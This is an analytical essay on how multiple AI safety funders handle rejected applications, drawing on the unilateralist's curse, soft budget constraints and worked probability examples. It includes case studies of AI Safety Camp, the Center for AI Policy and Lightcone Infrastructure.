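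The models also treat quality as the same for everyone. A borrower who won't repay one bank won't repay another, but funders differ in taste. Applicants can also rewrite a plan between applications, so a rejection of the old version is weaker evidence about the new one. Lauermann and Wolinsky's homeowner knows what kind of job she needs done, while people with weak projects often believe in them and would behave just like people with strong ones.

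Finally, a bank learns within a few years which of its loans failed. Research funders often never learn which of their grants failed, so they can't measure how much they lose to adverse selection, as Shaffer could for banks.

### Rejections seen from inside one fund

In 2023 a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) described about ten rejections and near-rejections, with details changed to hide the applicants' identities. Other funders or private donors had since paid for many of the projects.

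Another careful funder could have found some of the problems. An academic's application described the proposed work as a new line of safety research, in an area none of the fund's managers knew. The grantmaker found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said people in that subfield did this kind of work all the time. Another proposal used the right vocabulary and came with endorsements, but after careful reading nobody at the fund could tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.

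Other problems would not be visible to a later funder who read only the proposal, however carefully. One applicant had taken an earlier LTFF grant and produced no results and no explanation. Another funder had serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. In some cases the grantmaker had looked into rumours and found credible evidence of problems such as plagiarism or invented data. The factor of 5 for a favourable reading is far too generous in such cases, because a good proposal doesn't resolve these doubts.

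The grantmaker chose these cases partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm. Most rejections happened simply because the expected results didn't seem worth the money.

Several donors had told another LTFF manager that they funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, and they could do it faster. When the manager checked, the LTFF had already rejected some of these projects, and the manager doubted that others would have met its bar. In the running example, a donor who mistakes an LTFF rejection for an approval puts the chance that a project is strong at 56 percent when it is 12 percent.

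In one case, a grantmaker was looking into a few minor warning signs in an applicant's history when another funder made the grant, apparently after fewer checks. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the worries came true, and the grantmaker concluded that too much caution can do more harm than good. But one good outcome can't show that lighter checks are generally enough, because most minor warning signs probably turn out to be harmless and the checks are meant to catch the few that aren't.

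### Four reasons a project may have no money

The same grantmaker listed four explanations for why a project might still be unfunded when it reaches a new funder. Other funders may never have looked at it, or they may have rejected it for bad reasons, for reasons that don't matter to the new funder, or for good reasons. The new funder has trouble telling which explanation applies, and the odds that the project is worth funding depend heavily on it.

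If no funder has looked at a project, its lack of funding is no evidence about its quality, and the chance that it is strong stays at 20 percent. Suppose a funder finds an unfunded project and thinks it equally likely that the project never applied anywhere or that three funders judged it independently and refused. The chance that it is strong is then 12 percent, compared with 4 percent if the funder were certain of the three rejections.

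Funders sometimes reject a project for bad reasons, such as when the reviewer was tired or misunderstood the field. A rejection like this isn't evidence about the project's quality, and the new funder should ignore it. But nearly every applicant thinks the reviewer misunderstood, so their account is only weak evidence of why they were rejected.

A rejection for a reason that doesn't matter to the new funder, such as a legal limit or a narrow remit, should also not change the estimated chance that the project is good. If each funder turns away half of applications for reasons unrelated to quality and judges the rest on their merits, that chance falls from 20 percent to 16 after one rejection, 11 after three, and 7 after five.

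A rejection for lack of money can even be evidence that a project is strong. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors that more money would let it fund projects about as good as, or slightly worse than, those it had narrowly accepted or rejected. A project that a funder liked but couldn't afford has in effect passed one review, which in the example gives it a 56 percent chance of being strong.

Good reasons for a rejection lower the chance that a project is worth funding, but a later funder should be careful not to count them twice. If the academic was rejected because the work isn't new, and an expert then tells the later funder the same thing, that is still only one reason against the project. A rejection based on something the later funder can't check should keep its full weight.

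The reasons for earlier rejections can change a funder's estimate considerably, as the pair's bug-spotting study shows. A funder on Lightcone Commons who likes the study, and knows that TAIF and BlueDot both rejected it on its merits, should put the chance that it is strong at 28 percent. If BlueDot rejected it only for poor fit, the chance rises to 41 percent. The month it spent unfunded on Manifund adds little evidence, because perhaps no regrantor read the proposal. At ten-to-one stakes the study is worth funding either way, so the funder needn't spend a week finding out why BlueDot said no. The reason would matter much more if TAIF or BlueDot had rejected the pair over faked data.

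A funder could assume that any project without other backers has been rejected elsewhere, and refuse it. This is roughly the right policy when a strong project gains only as much as a weak one loses and all rejections are on the merits. But if all five funders in the example refused whatever one of them had rejected, half of the strong projects would get nothing. If a strong project gains ten times as much as a weak one loses, the funders together would lose more than two-fifths of the value they could have produced by deciding independently.

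The policy is hardest on newcomers. In 2023 the organisation Nonlinear offered to pass single applications to about 50 AI safety funders, arguing that large funders often have only one person review a proposal and so miss good ones. A commenter on the announcement had heard that new ventures without personal connections to the big funders kept being asked why nobody else was already funding them, and that some never got started because of it. A project without other funding may have been refused by several funders, or none may have read its proposal.

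## Is funding what others rejected merely wasteful, or can it do harm?

Most projects that several funders have rejected could at worst waste money. A few could leave the world worse off, and letting those go ahead with only one funder's approval is much more dangerous.

A harmful project can lose far more than it costs, and most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the grant. Suppose a clumsy $60,000 campaign would turn a group of legislators against AI safety, and this would be as bad as losing $2 million. The campaign would then do as much damage as 50 of the weak projects in the running example, which lose $40,000 each. If ten independent funders each had a 10 percent chance of accepting it, it would be funded 65 percent of the time, for an expected loss of $1.3 million. The ten funders lost about that much on all 100 projects in the running example, so adding one such campaign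 to the pool would roughly double the total loss.

### Why one optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want only the common good and can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, nobody should act, but one person who overestimates it by enough will. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate, even if the average is about right. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not.

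Let V be the true value of the action, and F(x) the probability that a person's error is below x. If V is negative, one person wrongly thinks the action good with probability

p = 1 − F(−V),

and at least one of N independent people does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for a polyarchy, except that p now depends on how harmful the project is and how large the errors are.

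The table shows the chance that at least one funder backs a harmful project, assuming funders' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100,000.

| Independent funders | True value −$100,000 | True value −$200,000 | True value −$300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 60% | 5% |

With ten funders, the highest estimate of the mildest project's value averages about +$54,000. The funder who pays for it probably thinks the other nine have missed something, and isn't careless or selfish.

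The right-hand column may be too reassuring. Funders rarely miss a harm that is much larger than their usual error, but their errors may also be larger for more harmful projects. If the standard deviation were $300,000, the worst project would have the same chances as the mildest one has in the table. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, expects larger errors for small risks of disaster, because people have little data on them and rely on theoretical models, reaching very different conclusions.

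### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people who could act alone should become less likely to do so, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. It still allows some people to act alone. There are three ways to follow it.

One option is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, and the people involved may not know who the others are. Sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous. People also often still disagree after they have heard everything.

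Each person can also ask what the action would be worth if their own estimate were the highest in the group. Sensible bidders at an auction do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner has usually overestimated it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate thresholds for the case where true values are spread around zero as widely as the errors are. If two people could act, each should do so only on an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. They don't need to communicate, but each needs a rough idea of how many others could act.

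The last is to act as the group decides without having to change one's own opinion. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go if they can't hold one. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because tall people are no more optimistic than others.

Here is how these rules would work for four funders with the same $100,000 errors.

| Rule | Chance that a project worth −$100,000 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +$100,000 goes ahead |
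|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can approve | 50% | 99.9% |
| Any one can approve, but only on an estimate of at least +$100,000 | 9% | 94% |
| One funder, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least three must approve | 1% | 88% |

Setting a higher standard for funding looks like the best tradeoff for funders who don't coordinate. It prevents most of the harm but leaves about one in seventeen good projects unfunded.

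Giving every funder a veto would be a poor remedy. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when anyone can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. A project worth +$100,000 would survive only 18 percent of the time if any of ten funders could veto it. Lightcone Commons avoids this by not letting funders block one another's grants.

The usual objection to the principle is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on leaking them among the people with access. Bostrom and colleagues concede this history, but answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

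*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against a general rule of deference, because people still face strong pressure to conform from friends, employers and funders, and such a rule would slow progress further. It says that anyone who wants to stop a project should name the specific harm. This seems right for most research. It is less convincing where the harm is irreversible, as several commenters on the post said, because nobody can then learn from the mistake.

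Armstrong asks whether a later check will catch the error. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of safety testing follow. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think worthless, because the bad ones will fail in the market. The curse matters most where such protections are missing. Armstrong's examples are small risks of disaster, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he says future AI involves all three.

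### When 99 of 100 funders say no

In a forum discussion about bringing more funders into the field, one participant imagined 100 funders who don't coordinate. Ninety-nine think a project is harmful, but one thinks it is good and pays for all of it, so the project goes ahead. The participant's examples included campaigns for regulation, efforts to draw attention to a little-known risk, and published analyses of the most promising ways to build artificial general intelligence.

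The case is plausible. If each funder has a 1 percent chance of liking a project, the chance that at least one likes it is 10 percent with ten funders and 63 percent with 100.

The lone funder should take the 99 seriously if they judged independently. If 90 of them followed one respected grantmaker, the count is closer to ten against one. The model also assumes that all funders want the same thing and disagree only because of errors in judgment. A funder who wants to slow AI development and one who thinks a slowdown would be a disaster may still disagree about a campaign after sharing all their evidence. In that case, the one who funds it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

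In another forum thread, a commenter objected that the curse doesn't apply to donations. Releasing rabbits is a single act, and it makes no difference who does it or whether a second person joins in. But donors can give any amount, so they can give a project too little as easily as too much.

This is correct if harm grows in proportion to spending and no donor can supply much of the budget. Suppose ten funders can each pay for a tenth of the project worth −$100,000. Each has a 16 percent chance of liking it, so on average it will raise 16 percent of its budget. The total reflects the average opinion, and the most optimistic funder has little influence.

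That objection doesn't hold for small AI safety grants. Most of the open funders can pay the whole $60,000 for a small project, and a dangerous method is either public or not, so the curse applies in full. If each of the ten funders would pay at most half, the project would need two of them, and its chance of going ahead would fall from 82 percent to 49 percent. The objection is strongest for organisations that need many millions of dollars, because few funders could support them alone.

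Another commenter in that thread gave an example meant to show that something like the curse still affects donors. One charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, and everyone knows it. A hundred others do 0.1 units per dollar, but they are so hard to judge that every donor overestimates at least one of them and gives to it. The objector replied that this is a different problem, the optimizer's curse, in which anyone who picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one they have overrated. That reply seems right. A single donor would make the same mistake, which wastes nine-tenths of the money but does no harm.

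### The 2023 argument about harm

Claire Zabel was replying to Kat Woods of Nonlinear when she said that a substantial fraction of rejected applications looked harmful. Woods was announcing the shared application to some 50 funders. *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* records that Woods often met people who were dejected because one funder had turned them down. She wanted to tell them that evaluation is noisy, that the best funders make mistakes, and that they needed only a handful of yeses from many people. Zabel agreed that evaluation is noisy but pointed out that persistence also works for harmful projects, because someone will eventually fund them.

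Woods answered that the donors in her network were already giving money away, and that more options might lead them to better projects. She said large funders could miss dangers that others would spot, or see dangers that weren't there. She doubted that anyone should be confident enough to keep a project from other funders. She thought that if you asked 100 informed people in effective altruism, the movement many of these funders belong to, it would be rare for more than half to call a project harmful.

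Zabel and Woods could both be right about the facts. As a commenter noted, a reviewer can be fairly sure that a quarter of applications are harmful without being sure about any particular one. If most evaluators like a harmful project, it would also win a majority vote, so the curse doesn't explain why it gets funded. The curse matters for projects that most funders would recognise as harmful, and neither Zabel nor Woods had a count of those.

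Woods's point about existing donors is weaker, because the same donors are more likely to fund a harmful project when every project can reach all of them. With the errors assumed in the first table, a project worth −$200,000 has an 11 percent chance of finding a backer among five funders and a 68 percent chance among 50. Higher bars or shared warnings would lower the 68 percent chance.

Two other participants distrusted the argument because of how people had used it. One said it centralised decisions in a small group without a strong enough track record. In the effective altruism movement, she said, she had heard it most from people who went on to do the most harm themselves. The other said it had concentrated funding in Open Philanthropy and its allies, and objected that Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI, one of the companies building the technology. He preferred to tell donors about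 the risk and trust them to decide.

The model assumes that funders' errors are random and centred on the truth, but a single dominant funder may err in the same direction every time. If it overrated a certain kind of project by $100,000, it would back half of the projects of that kind whose true value was −$100,000. Ten unbiased funders would between them back 82 percent of those projects, so centralisation can still mean fewer harmful grants. However, the dominant funder could put far more money into each of its mistakes, and no one else could make up for the good projects it was biased against.

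### Is a funder like a seed investor?

Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, thinks funders worry too much about bad grants. In a 2023 comment, he said he thought funding of this kind was more like investing in very young companies, where missing one Facebook costs more than backing 99 duds, than like admitting a class to Harvard, where average quality matters. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* also argues for many part-time grantmakers, saying that they know of opportunities professionals miss and that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000.

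Investors can lose only what they put in, whereas a grant can do harm beyond the money spent. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* contrasts the fund's work with venture capital for this reason. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* describes what happens when charity copies investment too closely. In an impact market, investors pay for a project early and hope to sell the credit for its results to a later funder. Credit for a disastrous project is worth nothing, just like credit for one that achieves nothing. If a project has a 10 percent chance of earning credit worth $1 million, investors will therefore value it at $100,000, even if everyone expects it to do more harm than good.

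Chen accepted that the risk of harm was real but said that how much it matters depends on the distribution of outcomes. In his first example, one of 100 projects is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 are worth about nothing, so funding all of them produces +600. In his second, two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each, and 95 are worth nothing. Funding everything then produces −1,000, and careful filtering matters a lot.

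Real funders don't fund everything, so the number of funders also matters. In the table, each funder independently accepts a highly valuable project with probability 0.5 and a harmful one with probability 0.1.

| Independent funders | One at +1,000, four at −100 | Two at +1,000, three at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +460 | +700 |
| 3 | +767 | +937 |
| 5 | +805 | +709 |
| 10 | +738 | +44 |
| 20 | +649 | −635 |
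| Every project gets funded | +600 | −1,000 |

In Chen's first example, having too many funders does little damage. In the second, three funders are best, and an eleventh would turn the total negative. A small group of funders who can tell good projects from harmful ones would also do better in the second example, because it has twice as many valuable projects to find.

Extra screening will sometimes stop good projects. If a new check stops 10 percent of the +1,000 projects, it must also stop more than 25 percent of the harmful ones to be worthwhile in the first example, but only about 7 percent in the second (taking all 100 projects as the starting point). Chen's figures also leave out the cost of the grants. The first portfolio breaks even if the average grant costs 6 units.

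Chen guessed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at the start. He cited Manifold, a prediction market company he also co-founded. It looked sketchy when it applied for an ACX grant, and the start-up programme Y Combinator had turned it down. Manifold is a good example of a false rejection, but it can't show how much harm the worst projects do.

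Kokotajlo and Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the usual reasons for expecting a few enormous successes are also reasons for expecting a few enormous failures. For example, a project that has a chance of achieving something very large also has some chance of crowding out a more competent team that would have achieved it, in which case the loss is as large as the hoped-for gain. The argument makes very harmful projects more plausible but doesn't show that they are as common as very good ones.

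The possibility of harm also changes how much a funder gains by stopping a bad grant. According to *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 post of advice to new grantmakers, moving $1 million from an ordinary project to one ten times as good creates $9 million of value, while stopping a $1 million grant to a project half as good as an ordinary one saves only $500,000. Finding great projects therefore matters far more than stopping mediocre ones. But if the bad grant would do as much harm as the great one does good, moving its money to an ordinary project is worth $11 million.

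To choose between Chen's two examples, a funder would need to know how common very harmful projects are, how bad they get, and how well reviewers can recognise them beforehand. It can't learn this quickly from track records. If each grant had a 3 percent chance of being very harmful, a fund would have a 54 percent chance of making 20 grants with no very harmful ones among them. Even if harm did occur, the fund might not notice it.

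### Which projects carry the risk

The type of project is a better guide. Akash, who compiled the 2023 exchange, guessed that more than half of the governance, policy and communications projects with a large potential benefit carry a real risk of harm. Such projects depend on the attention and goodwill of officials and the public, which other groups need too. One commenter wanted funders to lower their bar and worry less about harm, because there might be only months left to win a moratorium on AI development. Another replied that vague or unachievable campaigns could create opposition that would hurt later, better ones. A short deadline does make success more valuable, but it also leaves less time to repair any damage.

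Hazardous information is even harder to take back. Armstrong gives the example of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The virus might escape, or someone might misuse the published methods. The equivalents in AI safety include attack methods and findings that help companies build more capable systems. ARM Fund watches for work that might considerably speed up AI progress, and for "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safer than it is.

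Most technical studies carry much less risk. If the pair's bug-spotting study fails, it wastes $60,000 and six months. The main danger is that a list of bugs the models missed would help someone who wanted to plant one, but the pair could keep that list private. A funder who likes the study can reasonably pay for it even after three others have rejected it. If the pair wanted the same $60,000 to lobby legislators about planted bugs, the funder should first find out whether any of those three said no because they expected harm.

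## Can one funder end a failing research agenda?

One funder can rarely end a small research agenda by withdrawing its money, because another funder can cover the cost. A single funder has much more power over a large agenda. Economists have also found a reason why having many funders can make a bad project easier to stop, contrary to what the models discussed so far imply.

### Why a lone lender keeps paying

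In the late 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai described how state firms in socialist economies kept losing money because their managers knew the state would cover the losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Maskin (1996) notes that it was widespread in the centralised economies of Eastern Europe and much rarer in the West. Politics may explain part of the difference, since a government that has promised full employment can't easily let firms fail.

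*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on politics. Suppose each stage of a project costs $100,000. A good project finishes after one stage and earns more than it cost. A poor project has earned nothing after the first stage and needs a second. If the lender monitors it closely, the poor project brings in $130,000 when finished, after monitoring costs.

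No lender would knowingly start a poor project, because it costs $200,000 and brings in $130,000. But the lender can't tell good projects from poor ones until it has spent the first $100,000. Stopping then would lose all of that, while spending another $100,000 on the second stage would bring in $130,000 and reduce the total loss to $70,000, so the lender continues. It could threaten beforehand to cut off poor projects, but the people running them know the lender will be better off continuing, so they apply anyway.

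Now suppose the first lender has only $100,000, so somebody else has to finance the second stage. The new lender can't see how closely the first has monitored the project, and it wants a share of the proceeds. Because the first lender will keep only part of what its monitoring earns, it monitors less. The finished project is then worth less, say $90,000, so nobody will spend $100,000 to complete it, and the project ends. People who would lose out by starting a project that gets cancelled expect this and don't apply.

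Let V₁ be the value of the finished project with one lender and V₂ its value with two, both expressed as multiples of the cost of one stage. The number of lenders changes which projects get money only if V₁ > 1 > V₂. If V₂ is above 1, two lenders will refinance the project too, and if V₁ is below 1, even a single lender will stop.

Dewatripont and Maskin also let investors choose how large a lender to form. When V₁ > 1 > V₂, small lenders drive out large ones, because people with poor projects go only to lenders that might refinance them. The lender's spare cash matters here, rather than its size. A socialist state was a soft lender because it could print money. By the same logic, an AI safety funder whose budget is growing quickly, as several did in 2026, will find it harder to refuse a renewal than a funder that has already committed all its money.

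Small lenders' ability to refuse further funding can also discourage good projects. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project, which is very profitable but needs two stages. Small lenders would struggle to refinance this kind too, so capable people choose quick projects with modest returns, which makes it sensible for lenders to stay small. The economy can remain in this state even though everyone would be at least as well off with large lenders and long projects. Braun makes a similar complaint about ambitious safety research, which seldom has good short-term milestones.

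### Where research differs from lending

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a poor project is worth finishing once it is half done. Suppose a funder paid $60,000 for the pair's six-month bug-spotting study, and when the time ran out the pair needed another $30,000 to get results worth $50,000. The study was a mistake, since it would cost $90,000 in total. But any funder, old or new, could see that it was still worth finishing, because the first $60,000 was already spent.

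A failing agenda isn't worth even its next grant, so a lone funder that recognized this and cared only about results would stop. If it carries on, the likely reason is that it has misjudged the agenda or doesn't want to put people it knows out of work. The second reason resembles a case in the model, where a lender that also counts what the manager gains from finishing the project refinances more readily than one that counts only its own money. A charitable funder is probably closer to that kind of lender than a bank is.

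The threat of refusal also deters researchers less than it deters borrowers. It works only if having a project cancelled leaves people worse off than never starting it, and six months of salary and research experience are worth having even if nobody renews the grant. Strict funders can therefore end agendas without discouraging many people from starting them.

Whether one funder's refusal ends an agenda depends heavily on the size of the next grant. Suppose an agenda's main funder pulls out and nine others remain. As in the running example, each independently accepts a failing agenda with probability 0.1 and a sound one with probability 0.5.

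| How much each other funder can pay | Approvals needed | Failing agenda keeps its full budget | Sound agenda keeps its full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 of 9 | 61% | 99.8% |
| Half | 2 of 9 | 23% | 98% |
| A quarter | 4 of 9 | 1% | 75% |

If the other funders can each pay only a quarter of an agenda's budget, the main funder can almost always stop the failing agenda from continuing at full size. The same refusal would also cut a quarter of the sound agendas. But an agenda that can run on a quarter of its budget again needs only one approval, so the failing one has a 61 percent chance of surviving in some form. On average it keeps a little over a fifth of its money, so the main funder stops most of the waste but often doesn't end the agenda.

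The new funder's knowledge also matters. In the lending model, everybody can tell that a project is poor because it hasn't finished on time. But a new lender can't check the first lender's monitoring, so it offers less. A new AI safety funder may not even know that the project is late. An agenda that has run for five years can reach it as a proposal with a new title, and the funder will then judge it like any other. If it knew what the old funder had learned, it would usually refuse too.

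However, fresh judgement doesn't always favour applicants, because an agenda needs money every year. If all nine funders reconsider it from scratch each year and one approval is enough, its chance of being funded is 61 percent in any one year but 23 percent for three years in a row. If a funder that approves it once keeps funding it, the three-year chance stays at 61 percent. A failing agenda is therefore harder to stop once it has a loyal funder than when it has to win approval again every year.

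### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is a part-time online programme in which teams of newcomers to the field work on research or advocacy projects for about three months. In January 2024, its organisers announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) that they were running the ninth edition unpaid, had no savings left to do so again, and would not run a tenth without money. The ninth edition had 130 participants in 26 projects. A private donor had given €5,000, and five others had offered $7,000 on Manifund, which would be returned to them unless the camp raised another $21,000.

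Part of the shortage had nothing to do with the camp's quality. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers froze $255,000 that had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, in case FTX's creditors claimed it back. The $99,000 they had left from SFF was reserved for participants' stipends and could not pay staff.

The LTFF had also turned the camp down, in its case over quality. Habryka, who reviewed the application, said he still felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps. But the camp now relied more on the people leading each project, and he found almost all of them and their research directions unexciting. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but decided there were too few and recommended against a grant.

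The commenter Thomas Kwa thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason for declining. Kwa pointed out that better-known programmes such as MATS, which pairs promising researchers with established mentors, now attracted the strongest applicants, and that the camp listed only two papers from 2022 or later. Linsefors replied that MATS couldn't take everyone worth training and that its selection wasn't perfect. She said the camp set a low bar on purpose and that most of its value came from what participants went on to do. A former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, thought the camp did less good than MATS but cost perhaps a fiftieth as much.

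Both sides could be right, because former participants were judging what earlier camps had done for them, while Habryka was judging the plans for a later one. An early result from an evaluation the camp commissioned put its cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new safety researcher, but that estimate is also based on past camps, and it doesn't show how many of those people would have entered the field anyway.

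AI Safety Camp survived on small gifts. It reports that its tenth edition, in early 2025, ran on $103,000, of which $65,500 was raised through Manifund, $30,000 came from SFF's Speculators and $7,500 came from other private donors. That edition had 405 applications and 32 projects. SFF made no grant from its main round. The organisers received one enthusiastic comment from that round and a general explanation that SFF had been swamped by about 100 projects and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong.

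AI Safety Camp's organisers also explained why they thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to fund them. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, one organiser recalled that he had heard another training organisation had to adopt research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get its money, which the camp's organisers were not prepared to do. He had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that build advanced AI, and guessed that this hadn't helped.

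The budget for the next edition shows how far the camp could shrink. With $15,000, the organisers could have supported ten projects, though not run a full programme. With $40,000 and some leftover money, they could have paid two organisers $30,500 each and hosted 25 projects. Adding a third organiser raised the total to $70,000, and adding stipends for participants raised it to $300,000. To end the camp, a funder would have had to persuade every other donor not to give even $15,000.

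Austin Chen of Manifund made a small donation to the camp. He didn't understand why other funders weren't keen, and he wondered whether Habryka was right that its quality had fallen. He also had doubts about the organisers' support for campaigns to stop or pause AI development. Another donor, Lucius Bushnaq, was inclined to ignore the usual funders altogether because he thought they had repeatedly been wrong about the camp in the same direction. He had attended in 2022 and believed he might never have worked in the field without it.

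SFF then returned with an offer to match other donations to AI Safety Camp, up to $110,000. The camp had raised $20,000 towards this when it appealed for more. Because a match pays out only when others donate, it is a cautious way for a funder to support a project that its own evaluators disagree about. However, many of the donors likely to respond are former participants, who are already known to think highly of the camp.

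AI Safety Camp's 11th edition ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's events listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. The camp still lacked a third organiser. It asked for up to $126,000 to cover basic costs for the 12th edition and promised to examine the assumptions behind proposed projects more rigorously, which is close to what its critics had wanted.

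One line of research that passed through the camp shows even more clearly how little the field's general opinion can do. Its claim is that people can never keep advanced AI under control in the long run. Kwa was 90 percent sure that some of the writing behind it was crankery, and the response on the forums had been very negative. The co-founder Remmelt Ellen replied that critics should engage with the reasoning, and added that for those who wanted social proof, SFF had given the research's main author $170,000. SFF later granted another $135,000, bringing its total to $305,000, about three times what the camp's whole tenth edition ran on. The critics may be wrong about this work, but their opinion did not stop it, and its defenders could cite one funder's approval as evidence that it was sound.

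### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was set up in 2023 to persuade the US Congress to pass AI safety laws. In May 2025 its executive director appealed for donations and warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days if none came. It closed later that year.

The director published the replies from funders. Open Philanthropy wrote that it held CAIP's policy thinking in high regard and that CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first thought, but that it still had doubts about CAIP's political skills. It also said it set an especially high bar for this kind of organisation. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction, so money for such groups is scarce. Longview Philanthropy wrote that CAIP was doing good work, that there were more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund,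 and that it would be glad to consider CAIP again if it survived.

The LTFF had sent CAIP a standard rejection in March 2024. A year later, one of the LTFF's managers told CAIP's director he was worried that CAIP was conflating the problem of unreliable AI with that of AI wiping out humanity, and that it might give up a clear message to gain influence. The director pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction, and got no direct answer. Another person connected with the LTFF, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought that political advocacy in general was unpromising and that CAIP wasn't getting the results he was looking for.

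At SFF, one recommender said he was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people there. Another said there were more excellent US policy organisations than the round could fund.

The director thought the funders had never told him what success would look like. None gave him a score or a target, such as a number of meetings held or bills amended. He wrote that if he had known in 2023 what they expected for about $2 million, he might have turned the work down or redirected it towards what they wanted. He also counted about four people with a research background for every political advocate on the main funders' grantmaking teams, and suspected these teams were more comfortable with research.

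If he is right, the refusals share a bias and are weaker evidence against CAIP than the same number of independent judgments would be. The recommender's deference to others in Washington also suggests that the refusals were not fully independent. But ignorance of CAIP can't explain the former employee's doubts. The letters cite both doubts about the organisation and a lack of money for its whole category. CAIP's closure can't show which reason was decisive, or whether the funders were right.

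### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka leads, runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had supported it with money from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas, including the rationalist community. Moskovitz explained in public comments that supporting an area uses up a foundation's attention and reputation as well as its money. A foundation can leave a whole area for these reasons, so its exit is weak evidence about how well any one organisation there is doing.

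Habryka thought Lightcone's work had a large influence on how people think about AI risk and was worth far more than it cost. In November 2024 he asked the public for about $3 million to cover the following year. Lightcone raised roughly $2 million over the next few months and kept going. In early 2025 Linsefors still described it as short of money, but she saw no drop in quality.

Less than two years after the appeal, Moskovitz tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Habryka's Lightcone Commons, according to Manifund. The grants go to other projects, but the platform charges most funders an additional 3 percent fee. On a $45 million round, the fees would total at most about $1.3 million, since Lightcone waived the fee on the LTFF's share and lowers it for funders who move large amounts. So an organisation that has lost its main funder for one kind of work can sometimes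 earn money from the same person for another.

SFF's explanation to the camp suggests that a funder's departure can also hurt projects whose applications it never read. When Good Ventures left the area, Lightcone and many smaller projects had to turn to the same few remaining funders, which then had to raise their standards. A project could lose its chance of a grant because Good Ventures had stopped funding other projects. A large funder may therefore end more projects by leaving an area than by rejecting applications one at a time, but it can't choose which projects its departure ends.

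### Who replaced the money

The amount of money these three organisations needed partly explains what happened to them. The camp needed tens of thousands of dollars, so a handful of donors could keep it running. But Lightcone needed more than CAIP and survived, so other factors must have mattered too.

The organisations also differed in who could take over the cost. Lightcone had many readers who used LessWrong every week, some of them wealthy. The camp had former participants with jobs in the field. CAIP's work was aimed at congressional staff, who were never going to pay for it. Its other possible donors had trouble seeing what it had achieved and couldn't deduct their donations.

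Readers and former participants have seen the project for themselves, so unlike the newcomer in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, they don't need to rely on the first funder's word. They can quickly replace a large funder that has made a mistake, but they can also keep a failing project going, because the people who stay in touch are mostly those who liked it. One participant in the camp's previous edition told Linsefors that they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere, and people like that are unlikely to comment on a fundraiser.

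Some organisations could shrink more easily than others. The camp could drop stipends, then an organiser, then half of its projects, and still be recognisably the same programme. A lobbying group depends on its relationships with officials, and CAIP's director warned that closing would damage them for whoever came next. The camp's organisers similarly said that if the camp stopped and they moved on to other jobs, somebody would have to rebuild it from nothing. A funder that refuses a renewal, expecting to reverse the decision if it turns out to be wrong, may find that the organisation no longer exists.

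Two of these three projects survived their main funder's refusal, but the true survival rate could be much higher or much lower. Three cases are too few to estimate it, and these three are well known because they appealed to the public. Organisations that quickly replaced a lost grant and researchers who gave up after a rejection would have had no reason to do that. The available accounts may also be one-sided, because people who write at length about a refusal tend to think it was wrong, while funders usually say little about the applicants they turn down.

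### Scientists who just missed a grant

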